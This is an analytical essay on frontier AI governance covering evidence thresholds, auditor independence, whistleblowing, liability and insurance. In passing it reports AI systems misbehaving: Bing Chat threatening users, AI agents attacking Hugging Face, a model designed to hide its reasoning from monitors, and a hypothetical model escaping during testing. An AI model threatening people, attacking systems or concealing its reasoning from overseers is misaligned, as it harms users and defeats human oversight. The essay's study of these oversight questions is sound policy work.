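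Rare disasters create a similar problem. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of warnings. If someone had revised the safety standard after the ninth flight using only the results so far, they might have relaxed it.

### Rules before evidence, or evidence before rules

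Lawmakers have to decide how much evidence to wait for before writing a standard into law. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, and said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy".

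Casper and colleagues objected to this position in February 2025, arguing that a high bar of proof favours delay because the companies that a law would regulate hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research for years while they resisted regulation.

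Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. A process rule limits how the developer does it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They argue that it is not a reason to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

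One list of 15 process goals includes registering models, reporting incidents, documenting security and commissioning independent risk assessments. According to the same source, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one.

Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a flaw may be creating evidence against the employer, so the company has a reason to discourage such emails. A legal duty to document risks would weaken that reason and give auditors records to examine.

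Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", and they are probably right about registration alone. But their list also includes independent assessments, and an AAL-2 audit could cost more than $1 million and occupy scarce experts for months. The largest developers can easily afford this, but the shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Requiring more audits than the available auditors can perform would encourage the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues fear.

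The California report appeared four months later, in June 2025. Newsom had requested it in the month of his veto. Five of the 17 researchers worked on it, including Rishi Bommasani, its lead writer. Bommasani and colleagues accept much more than proof of harm as evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and theory. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

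They take up what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which a government may adopt useless measures if it acts early or be unprepared if it waits. They recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Casper and colleagues include all four, in some form, among their 15 goals. Both groups use the history of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue that outsiders must be able to check what companies say.

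The two sides largely agree about what to do first. They differ more over marginal risk, which here means the risk added compared with older technology. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to centre their decisions on it. Casper and colleagues point out that opponents of regulation also use it to argue for waiting, and that any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculation.

They also differ in how much they trust the companies. The California report proposes to "trust but verify", and says it does not mean to attribute the tobacco industry's motives to AI developers. Casper and colleagues start from the companies' conflict of interest and expect them to exploit calls for more research. This affects how much each would leave to voluntary disclosure, but the difference is small enough that Bommasani and Casper both co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* the following year.

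Neither group says how much evidence would justify moving from process rules to substantive limits. A process rule gives an auditor something definite to check, such as whether a developer assessed the risk of a cyberattack before release. But the auditor can't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable until someone has decided how much risk is too much.

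## Who pays for evidence and what follows from bad findings

A developer that knows exactly what a standard requires may still ignore it because it expects its rivals to ignore it too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that developers have more to gain from cooperating on safety than they often realise, but that they need to trust each other first. Evidence can give them some reason to do so.

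### When a rival can check

Suppose two developers each choose between testing a new model carefully and racing to release it. The table shows what one developer gains in each case, and its rival faces the same choice. The numbers are invented and do not come from the paper.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Developer races | 7 | 4 |

If the developer were sure that its rival was racing, it would race too and get 4 instead of 0. If it were sure that its rival was careful, it would also be careful and get 10 instead of 7. When it is unsure, it has to compare averages. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful:

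average gain from care = 10p

average gain from racing = 7p + 4(1 − p)

Care has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%, so a developer that puts *p* at 40% will race. If an assessor it trusts then reports that the rival is testing carefully, and the developer raises its estimate to 90%, it expects 9 from care and 6.7 from racing, so it chooses care without anyone having to fine it.

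Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call this condition high trust and name four others that concern the payoffs. Cooperation is easier if both developers gain a lot when both are careful (shared upside) and both lose a lot when neither is (shared downside). It also helps if a careful developer loses little when its rival races (low exposure) and a racing developer gains little from its rival's care (low advantage). They add that people can misjudge these payoffs, for example by caring too much about who is ahead, and that correcting such mistakes would make cooperation more likely.

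Evidence alone is not enough if racing against a careful rival brings a large advantage. If the payoff from doing so were 12 instead of 7, the developer would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Proof of the rival's restraint would only confirm that racing was especially profitable. An expected penalty of 5 for racing would solve this by lowering the payoff from racing to 7 against a careful rival and −1 against a racing one, so care would be better in both cases.

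Fast evidence can have a similar effect when developers face the same choice repeatedly. With the payoff of 12, two careful developers would each earn 80 over eight quarters. If one raced, and the other noticed after one quarter and raced from then on, the first would earn only 40. Racing first would earn more than staying careful only if it stayed secret for more than six of the eight quarters.

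Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). But a competitor has to believe the evaluator before it will slow down, and it may reasonably ask who pays the evaluator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence on how payment affects auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under a scheme that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year.

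A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but these rules did not prevent dishonest reporting.

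The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system and left the others under the existing one.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
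| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% of readings without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also back-checked a sample of plants under the existing system so the researchers could see how honest its auditors were.

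Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured figures that looked legal but not too good, since 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all the pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

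In the reformed system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, which makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the existing system strongly influenced the estimate, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

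The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The pattern of penalties probably explains this. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Better evidence changed behaviour mainly where an honest report was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

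Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They think the parts work best together. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business.

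Some of this would be hard to copy for frontier AI. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants, while only a few organisations can assess the handful of frontier developers. Random assignment achieves little with so few assessors to choose from. AI assessors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is expensive to learn about a client. A regulator could still choose the assessor and keep it for several years.

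Back-checks are harder still. Two laboratories can measure the same smoke with the same instruments, but a large gap between two AI assessors' scores may only mean that one was better at elicitation. Back-checks would work better for plain facts, such as whether the assessor tested the model that customers use.

The payment system is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a pool, and a regulator or independent body could pay the assessors from it. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, a $5 million contribution would be 0.025% of turnover. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors, and that the effect in Gujarat could have faded after two years if the back-checkers had begun to collude with the auditors. But the conflict of interest they studied also exists outside pollution auditing. In every audit market they knew of, the client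 hired the auditor directly.

### The credit-rating agencies

Finance has had the same problem with much larger consequences. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to judge how safe they were. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl explains that if one agency refused to give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

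Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored ratings judged these securities more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

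Scholl was attacking a proposal for a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs), government-licensed private bodies that would certify AI developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, had argued that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. On this view, elected officials should decide which outcomes are acceptable, and technical experts should decide whether a developer achieves them. An IVO that failed to secure those outcomes could lose its licence.

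Scholl thinks developers would choose the fastest and cheapest IVO that the government allowed, and he doubts that customers would correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because they could be inside during a fire, but someone who buys AI services may see lax oversight as a sign that the supplier concentrates on useful features. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the customer. Scholl also doubts that facts can stay out of politics, noting that vaccines became a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe.

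The licence is Fathom's best answer to the comparison with rating agencies, since an IVO that lost its licence would lose its whole business. But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate, and the threat of losing it did not stop them falsifying readings. A government that waited for a catastrophe before withdrawing a licence could leave a lax IVO in business for years. The threat of withdrawal would be much more credible if officials regularly repeated some of each IVO's work.

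An IVO might also depend on each client more than a rating agency did, because there are so few frontier developers. If it had five clients paying equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a fifth. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that American experience shows this incentive isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

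Scholl accepts that random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs better at measuring safety. The Gujarat trial suggests a way to keep competition under random assignment, because auditors there competed for accuracy bonuses rather than for clients. But rewarding the most accurate auditor requires knowing the right answer. A second reading is close enough for pollution, but nobody has an equally good check for many of the dangers of frontier AI.

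### How AI assessors get their money

METR, the best-known assessor of frontier developers, is a nonprofit that depends on donations. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR therefore avoids the rating agencies' most obvious conflict of interest, because it loses no fee if it publishes something a developer dislikes.

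METR still needs the developers' cooperation. An assessor that loses access to a company can't finish its research there, so it has some of the same incentive to be lenient as an auditor hoping for another contract. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators worried that companies could influence reviews by controlling access and publication.

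SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

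The objection about authority is correct, and no funding arrangement would fix the problem. The objection about independence is less conclusive. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August report understated the company's acceleration, and revealed the scale of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. These findings show that METR is willing to embarrass developers, but not how often it has softened or dropped a finding.

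Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a large consultancy, so a fee from Anthropic would be a small part of its income. But such a firm may also hope to sell a developer other services. Partly for this reason, American law restricts which other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

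Donors may have interests too. AVERI, Brundage's institute, develops auditing standards but does not intend to conduct audits as a business. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include Fathom, which wants a market of private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards and would like auditors to check them. Current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives, have also given money. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides most of the funding.

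Donations are unlikely to pay for enough audits. AVERI's entire target is $6.5 million a year, and a single audit at the third AI Assurance Level would cost several million dollars a year. Assessors also compete for staff with the companies they assess, which can pay far more.

Brundage wants an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would pay better than the government to attract people with AI expertise, and it could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. He also suggests legal protection for auditors whose findings companies do not want to hear. Such a body could do the work of Gujarat's back-checkers, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors unless lawmakers changed that too.

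### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to an outside researcher. According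 to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

The company and the researchers disagree about why the dismissals happened.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, which went beyond contact with an outside assessor | A pretext for punishing people who spoke out about safety or worked with outsiders |
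| Contact with outsiders | The company had not approved Signal for this use, but this was not the only reason | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked the company to remove it, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |
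| Explanation | The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled | They say they never received a written explanation |

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to keep its model designs secret, since they are among its most valuable information. Anthropic also withholds its architectures from METR. But the three researchers were worried about those same designs. They had urged companies to avoid architectures that would hide a model's reasoning from the people who monitor it, and it was hard for them to discuss this concern without coming close to the secret.

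The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that METR declined to comment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but the company gave no details, possibly for legal reasons.

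The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. An employee who does not know which conversation ended a colleague's career may avoid all such conversations. If many of Korbak's former colleagues are afraid to speak, outsiders can infer less from their silence than before.

In a letter after their dismissal, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, maintain open discussion with outside researchers, and set clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, and thinks that only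 actions that require a sacrifice from the company could now reassure its staff.

OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo may interview made the rules somewhat clearer, because people on it know they are allowed to talk. But the list also gives managers a good idea of who supplied an unwelcome finding.

### Punishing what a developer discloses

A law can discourage a company from looking for problems. Suppose a model breaches a standard and the developer could discover this by running a test. If it doesn't run the test, outsiders have a 20% chance of finding the breach. If it runs the test and hides the result, they have a 30% chance, because the test leaves records and witnesses. If it reports the result, they are certain to know.

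The table gives the developer's expected penalty under different rules. It leaves out the cost of the test and of fixing the problem, and all the figures are invented. In the last row, a developer that skips the test also faces an 80% chance of a separate $150 million fine, since a regulator can easily notice a missing test report.

| Rule | Does not look | Looks and hides | Looks and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
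| $100 million fine for any breach | $20 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| Leniency: the fine falls to $15 million if the developer reports the breach | $20 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| Concealment penalty: the fine rises to $400 million if the developer hid the breach | $20 million | $120 million | $100 million |
| Bounty: whistleblowers raise the chance of exposing a hidden breach to 80% | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
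| Concealment penalty and a legal duty to test | $140 million | $120 million | $100 million |

Under an ordinary fine for breaches, a developer does best by not testing for them. A penalty for concealment or a bounty for employees who report breaches makes hiding one more expensive, but neither removes the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer that never ran the test has nothing to hide and its employees have nothing to report. Both remedies therefore need to be combined with a duty to test.

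Leniency can work without such a duty if the discount is large enough. The fine for a reported breach has to be lower than the expected penalty for not looking, which is $20 million here, so the discount has to exceed 80%. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding the breach, a discount of just over 50% would be enough. A regulator with weak evidence therefore has to offer a much larger discount than one with good assessors.

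The drawback is that leniency reduces the penalty a developer can expect for committing a breach. In the table, the lowest expected penalty falls from $20 million to $15 million. Lawmakers can limit this by refusing leniency for deliberate or repeated breaches and for those the developer does not promptly fix.

The best-known estimate of the effect of leniency comes from antitrust law. The US Justice Department spares the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess from prosecution. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller estimated that the programme raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and reduced the formation rate by 59%. These figures rest on a statistical model, because nobody can count undetected cartels. Each cartel member also has to worry that another will confess first, whereas a developer that breaks a standard by itself has a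 similar worry only if one of its employees might go to the authorities.

Financial regulators are also more lenient with companies that report their own violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has published criteria for this since 2001, but it is hard to know how many of those companies would have stayed silent without the prospect of leniency.

The Enron scandal shows how severe the penalty for concealment can be. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, of obstruction after the firm destroyed documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Congress had meanwhile passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation. Scholl notes that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business,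 because so few remain. Governments might be just as reluctant to ruin one of a handful of AI developers or qualified assessors.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, offers some encouraging evidence for bounties. The paper examines alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

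Since 2010, American law has let the SEC pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. If the bounties Brundage suggests for frontier AI worked this way, their appeal would depend on the size of the fines. A single maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which would not qualify under the SEC's rule. A $600 million fine under the EU's AI Act would produce a bounty of at least $60 million.

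A bounty also pays only if someone has broken a rule. The OpenAI researchers would have earned no bounty for warning about models that hide their reasoning unless a binding standard had forbidden developers to build such models.

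## How liability, insurance and licensing rely on standards

Courts, insurers, private certifiers and licensing agencies can all attach consequences to a safety standard, but only if it is clear enough for them to apply. A developer can lose a lawsuit for ignoring a standard, even one that no law required it to follow. Licensing agencies act before a product goes on sale, and courts after somebody has been hurt.

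### How a court can adopt a voluntary standard

In American law, someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care, and that this caused their injury. The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects. Judges and juries decide what that level is case by case, often by looking at what the rest of the industry does.

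*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. It relies on a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo because they had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had no receiver at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save.

Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the comparison into a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when:

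B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a classifier costs $5 million and makes a $2 billion cyberattack one percentage point less likely. The classifier is worth $20 million, so a developer that left it out was negligent. If it makes the attack only a tenth of a percentage point less likely, it is worth $2 million and leaving it out was reasonable. Nobody can currently estimate *P* well enough to tell a jury which of these estimates is right. If there is a published standard, the court can ask whether experts had already recommended the classifier, which is easier to answer.

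Kierans and colleagues think courts could use the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to judge whether a developer was negligent. Leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that mention the framework. A companion document on generative AI suggests that developers prepare a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system whose risks are unacceptable. According to Kierans and colleagues, many developers do not appear to have such a plan, so a court could find them negligent.

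This is plausible, but they cite no ruling about AI. NIST tells organisations to apply the framework as best suits their needs and resources, so a developer could easily argue that it did. The missing plan would also matter only if having one would have prevented the injury.

The tugboat rule also applies to companies that follow their industry's standard. Even if every developer adopted the same weak standard, a court could still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Negligence law is therefore a useful check on a standard that the industry has captured. But developers have less to gain from following a standard because they can never be sure it will protect them.

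Courts could take a long time to settle the matter. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that most injury cases are dismissed or settled, and very few produce a ruling that other courts can follow. He also objects that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards, and that the facts of whichever cases came first would shape them.

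### Proving the cause

A victim who proves a clear breach must still show that it caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues note that courts already find it hard to separate a doctor's mistake from a fault in the AI system the doctor consulted. Causation could be much harder to prove with a frontier model, because a criminal may have used three companies' models, some public documents and a good deal of personal skill.

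Courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so when a safeguard works only some of the time, a developer that omits it may pay for less or more damage than it caused. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that would have stopped 40% of attacks, and attacks on 100 hospitals cause $10 million of damage each. The omission caused about $400 million of the damage, but no individual hospital can show that the safeguard would probably have saved it, so the developer may pay nothing. If the safeguard would have stopped 60% of attacks, the developer may have to pay all 100 hospitals a total of $1 billion, although the omission caused only about $600 million of the damage.

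Access to the developer's records would help victims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Kierans and colleagues say it is now unclear whether European victims will get such evidence.

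### Punitive damages for near misses

Liability also deters a company poorly when the harm could exceed its assets, for the reason Shavell gave. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money. In simplified form:

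punitive damages = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $10 million. The same flaw also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a smaller accident. If a court would award $500 million after the smaller accident, the developer would expect before release to pay $10 million, which equals the expected cost it imposes on others.

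The idea works only if smaller accidents tend to come before large ones and have the same cause. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never cause the smaller accident that Weil's proposal requires. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that an award should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, Weil's award would be 100 times the compensation. Legislators could change the rule on conduct, but the limit on the ratio comes from the Constitution.

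Weil also favours holding developers strictly liable for some AI harms, meaning they would pay even if they had been careful. A court would then need no standard of care, though the victim would still have to prove what caused the harm.

### How an insurer prices a standard

An insurer can give a developer a reason to follow a standard before anything goes wrong. It asks which safeguards the developer has, checks the answers or relies on a certificate, and sets a premium. It can also make a safeguard a condition of cover. A simple premium is:

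premium = chance of a claim × average claim × (1 + margin)

The margin covers the insurer's costs and profit. The table uses invented numbers, including an assumed margin of 50% and an assumed average claim of $50 million.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a claim | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 4% | $2 million | $3 million |
| Certified safeguards | 2.5% | $1.25 million | $1.875 million |

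The certificate saves the developer $1.125 million a year. That would pay for an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, but perhaps not for one at the second level. It would not cover much delay, since postponing a release by a week cost up to $385 million in the earlier example. A discount of this size could persuade a developer to improve its paperwork or buy a better monitoring system, but it would barely affect when the developer released a model.

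Insurers can also punish false claims about safeguards. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers said it protected only the firewall this way. The two sides agreed to void the policy. Whether a company uses multifactor authentication is a specific enough question for an answer to be wrong, whereas "Are your models safe?" is too vague.

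### Why catastrophes strain insurance

The 4% and 2.5% in the table would normally come from records of past claims. Frontier AI has few such records, and a short period without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five developers operate for three years and none causes a catastrophe. This is consistent with a yearly risk of zero, but even if the yearly risk were 18% per developer, there would be about a one in 20 chance of the same result.

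Missing data also harms competition. If ten insurers guess at the same risk, the one with the lowest guess can offer the lowest premium and win the business, which economists call the winner's curse. The developer then pays a premium based on the most optimistic guess.

Insurers also depend on their customers having accidents at different times. Imagine 1,000 companies that use AI models, each with $10 million of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and would very rarely get more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average yearly payout is $100 million in both cases, but the insurer could go bankrupt in the second.

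Cyber insurance has had both problems. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from Ukraine across the world and hit many insured companies at once. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers argued for years that an exclusion for acts of war released them from paying. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks. By then a wave of ransomware had already pushed up premiums. At the end of 2021 American buyers were paying more than twice as much as a year before, according to the broker Marsh.

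Ransomware made insurers stricter about basic safeguards such as multifactor authentication. But MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Brundage also says it is not obvious to him that cyber insurance is a great success.

The nuclear industry has a better record. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which helped bring about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the result as strict liability for reactor operators, combined with private and public insurance and a federal backstop.

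The private cover has two layers. Operators buy about $500 million of cover for each plant site from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. AI developers have no such arrangement, though there are few enough of them to set one up.

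*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site accurately and have earned a profit. Their pool has a state-approved monopoly, so no rival that underestimates the risk can undercut it, and it can spread a rare loss over decades of premiums.

Cristian Trout applied this precedent to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposed that frontier developers should bear strict but limited liability for events that cause, or could easily have caused, a catastrophe, and that the law should require them to insure against that liability. He expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, because they would pay for the accidents. He presents this as a way to support regulation, not replace it.

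His proposal deals well with the winner's curse and with developers that could not otherwise pay, but less well with the very largest disasters. Policy limits cap nuclear insurers' losses, so an insurer with a $500 million limit has the same financial interest in preventing a $1 billion accident as a $1 trillion one. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, more than ten times the American nuclear industry's total cover.

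An AI incident is also harder to define in a contract than a release of radiation, which is fairly easy to recognise. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover each kind needs. A standard for classifying incidents would therefore help insurers even before they had enough claims to price the risk.

### Certification in return for legal protection

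Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the goals and license several private regulators. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

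Ball's 2025 proposal builds on this but makes participation voluntary. He was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit behind independent verification organisations (IVOs), when he wrote it, though he says the views are his own. The scheme has these steps:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
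3. A developer chooses a body, which certifies it and audits it once a year.
4. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer for injuries that result from other people's misuse of its models.
5. The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

The legal protection in step 4 is a safe harbour. It would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Other laws, such as those on civil rights, would still apply. The developer could also still be sued over its own use of its models, for example by people defrauded by a model that escaped during an internal test.

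| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | Fathom's IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | Government sets goals | The private bodies write the standards | Elected officials set acceptable outcomes |
| Must a developer take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Main threat to a lax certifier | Loss of its licence | Loss of its licence, which also ends its clients' safe harbour | Loss of its licence |

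Under Ball's scheme, a certified developer knows which standard applies, and a jury cannot later decide that it should have done more to stop a misuse. In exchange, the public gives up the right to sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. Someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud could still sue the fraudster, but fraudsters are often impossible to find.

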